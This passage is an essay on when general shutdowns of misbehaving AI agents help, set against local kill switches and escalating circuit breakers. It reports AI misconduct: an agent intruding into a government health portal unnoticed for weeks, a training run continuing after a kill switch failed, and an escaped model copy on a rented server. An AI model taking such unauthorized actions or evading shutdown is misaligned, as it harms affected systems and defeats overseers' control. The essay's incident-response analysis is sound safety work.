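If owners have to check every system before restarting it, a general shutdown can create more work than it replaces. Suppose 40 of 1,000 agents are misbehaving. Investigating those 40 at five team-days each takes 200 team-days. If responders stop all 1,000 and spend half a team-day checking each one before it restarts, the checks alone take 500 team-days.

A general shutdown may still be worthwhile, because stopped agents do no further harm while they wait to be checked. It works best if the owners' ordinary staff can do the checks, leaving the specialists free for the 40 serious cases. It also works well if one repair makes all the systems safe, as with the 737 MAX. It works badly if nobody knows what to check for, because the owners will then either keep useful systems off for months or restart them without knowing whether they are safe.

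A shutdown also can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June and that the company found out on 11 August. The intrusion could not have prompted a halt during those 54 days.

### Owners, open models and missing authority

The airspace order went to one network of controllers, but an order to stop all AI agents of a given kind might have to reach thousands of companies, many of which do not know exactly which agents they are running. In a survey by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing AI agents, 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in use. Another 24% of respondents had found unregistered agents running, according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*.

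Only 36% of those polled said they could contain an agent incident in under 24 hours. At that rate, about 14 of the organisations in the forty-incident week would contain their incident within a day and 26 would not. The poll comes from ServiceNow, a vendor that gains if companies think they are unprepared. Respondents were also judging themselves, and "contain" may mean more than switching off one agent. Still, OpenAI's slow manual halt on 20 September suggests that slow containment is a real problem, even at a well-equipped company.

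Open-weight models are harder to stop. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer can take down the download page but can't withdraw the copies people already have. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, so many of them are capable enough to do serious work. A hospital that runs its scheduling agent on an open-weight model can still switch the agent off, but a regulator that wanted it shut down would first have to find out that the hospital was running it.

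Even a partial shutdown could help. If a shutdown order reached 90% of the organisations with misbehaving agents, four of the forty incidents would continue, and the imagined responders could handle four in a day. The shutdown would help much less if those four included the laboratory's escaped copy.

Dependence on AI systems also makes a general shutdown harder. Travellers could wait two days for a flight in 2001, but a hospital may have no staff left who know how to run its bookings by hand. This problem was small when the June models were suspended because they had been in use only briefly, though a British minister said the suspension had affected customers in the United Kingdom as well as the United States. He used it to argue for technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on systems that another government can cut off.

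It is also unclear who may order a shutdown. The June directive used export controls, a legal power over foreigners' access to technology, and American users lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. Christopher Padilla, who formerly ran American export controls, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a method of bypassing safeguards.

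Organisations could settle some of this in advance. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked coordinated plans for responding to AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, though RAND arranged an independent review. A coordinated plan could name who may order a disruptive halt and set the conditions for ending it, but a private plan cannot give anyone legal power over another company's systems.

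### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how drastic a halt should be. It covers emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most incidents in the forty-incident week would be far milder, but the framework's distinctions are useful for them too.

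In an accidental emergency, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically interrupt the connection and can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. In an adversarial emergency, an AI system is working against human control. Officials should then escalate deliberately, get approval from higher levels for each harsher step, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat has gone.

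| Severity | Circuit breakers for accidental cases | Escalation for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: local measures are enough | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: critical infrastructure needs restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international coordination |
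| Class 2: infrastructure needs an emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

The measures in the last row could themselves endanger billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for the most extreme threats. He also wants societies to prepare for shutdowns so that they do less harm, for instance by protecting food and medicine supplies. Officials are more likely to switch a system off in time if they know that people can manage without it. Similarly, a hospital that practised booking patients on paper once a year would find it easier to switch off its booking system.

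The framework has two weaknesses in an overload. To use it, responders need to know whether a case is accidental or adversarial, which busy investigators may not have had time to find out. It also matches the response to the severity of each incident, and forty unrelated failures could each belong in Class 0 or below it. The table has no provision for a stronger response when too many mild cases are open at once.

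Circuit breakers also suit accidents that spread between connected systems better than unrelated failures. Gruetzemacher expects accidental emergencies to end when the connection between the systems breaks. Breaking the connection could have helped in the Microsoft outage, where failing servers passed their load to healthy ones. It wouldn't help if a bank's refund agent and a freight company's routing agent failed at the same time, because the two aren't connected.

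A kill switch at each organisation would help with unrelated failures, because it works without a specialist and all forty could operate at the same time. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should fail safe, so that a fault in the breaker disconnects the system. For example, an agent could need new permission every hour and stop if nobody gave it. Overstretched staff would then find the agent stopped, not still acting without approval. When OpenAI's automatic switch failed in September, the run continued.

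False alarms also limit this approach. OpenAI now uses monitors that can stop its released Astra models, and warns that the monitors may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a monitor mistakenly stops a hospital's agent every week, the staff may eventually turn the monitor off.

### The easiest and hardest cases to shut down

A general shutdown works best when the failures share something that one person can switch off.

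| What is failing | Who could stop it | What has to happen before restart |
|---|---|---|
| One company's own training runs | The company | The company checks its systems |
| One closed model | Its developer, within hours | One repair, then local clean-up |
| One open-weight model | Everyone who runs a copy | One repair that every owner has to install |
| Unrelated systems from many developers | Each owner, or a government with power over them all | A separate diagnosis and repair for each failure |

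Suppose forty agents misbehave in one week and all run on the same closed model, which 2,000 organisations use. The developer can stop them by disabling the model, but this interrupts about 50 systems for each faulty one. If the forty agents have nothing in common and 100,000 agents are in use, a shutdown that covers every possible failure interrupts all 100,000, or 2,500 for each faulty one. Responders would also have to find forty different faults before they could say which agents are safe to restart.

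Responders who already know about the forty failures do not need a general shutdown, because each owner can switch off its own agent, and all forty can do so on the same afternoon. A general shutdown adds protection only against failures that nobody has found yet and those whose owners cannot or will not act. For unrelated failures, forty reliable local switches would provide most of the protection of a general shutdown with much less disruption. Responders would still have to find the laboratory's copy on its rented server, and the hospital would still need someone to book its patients.
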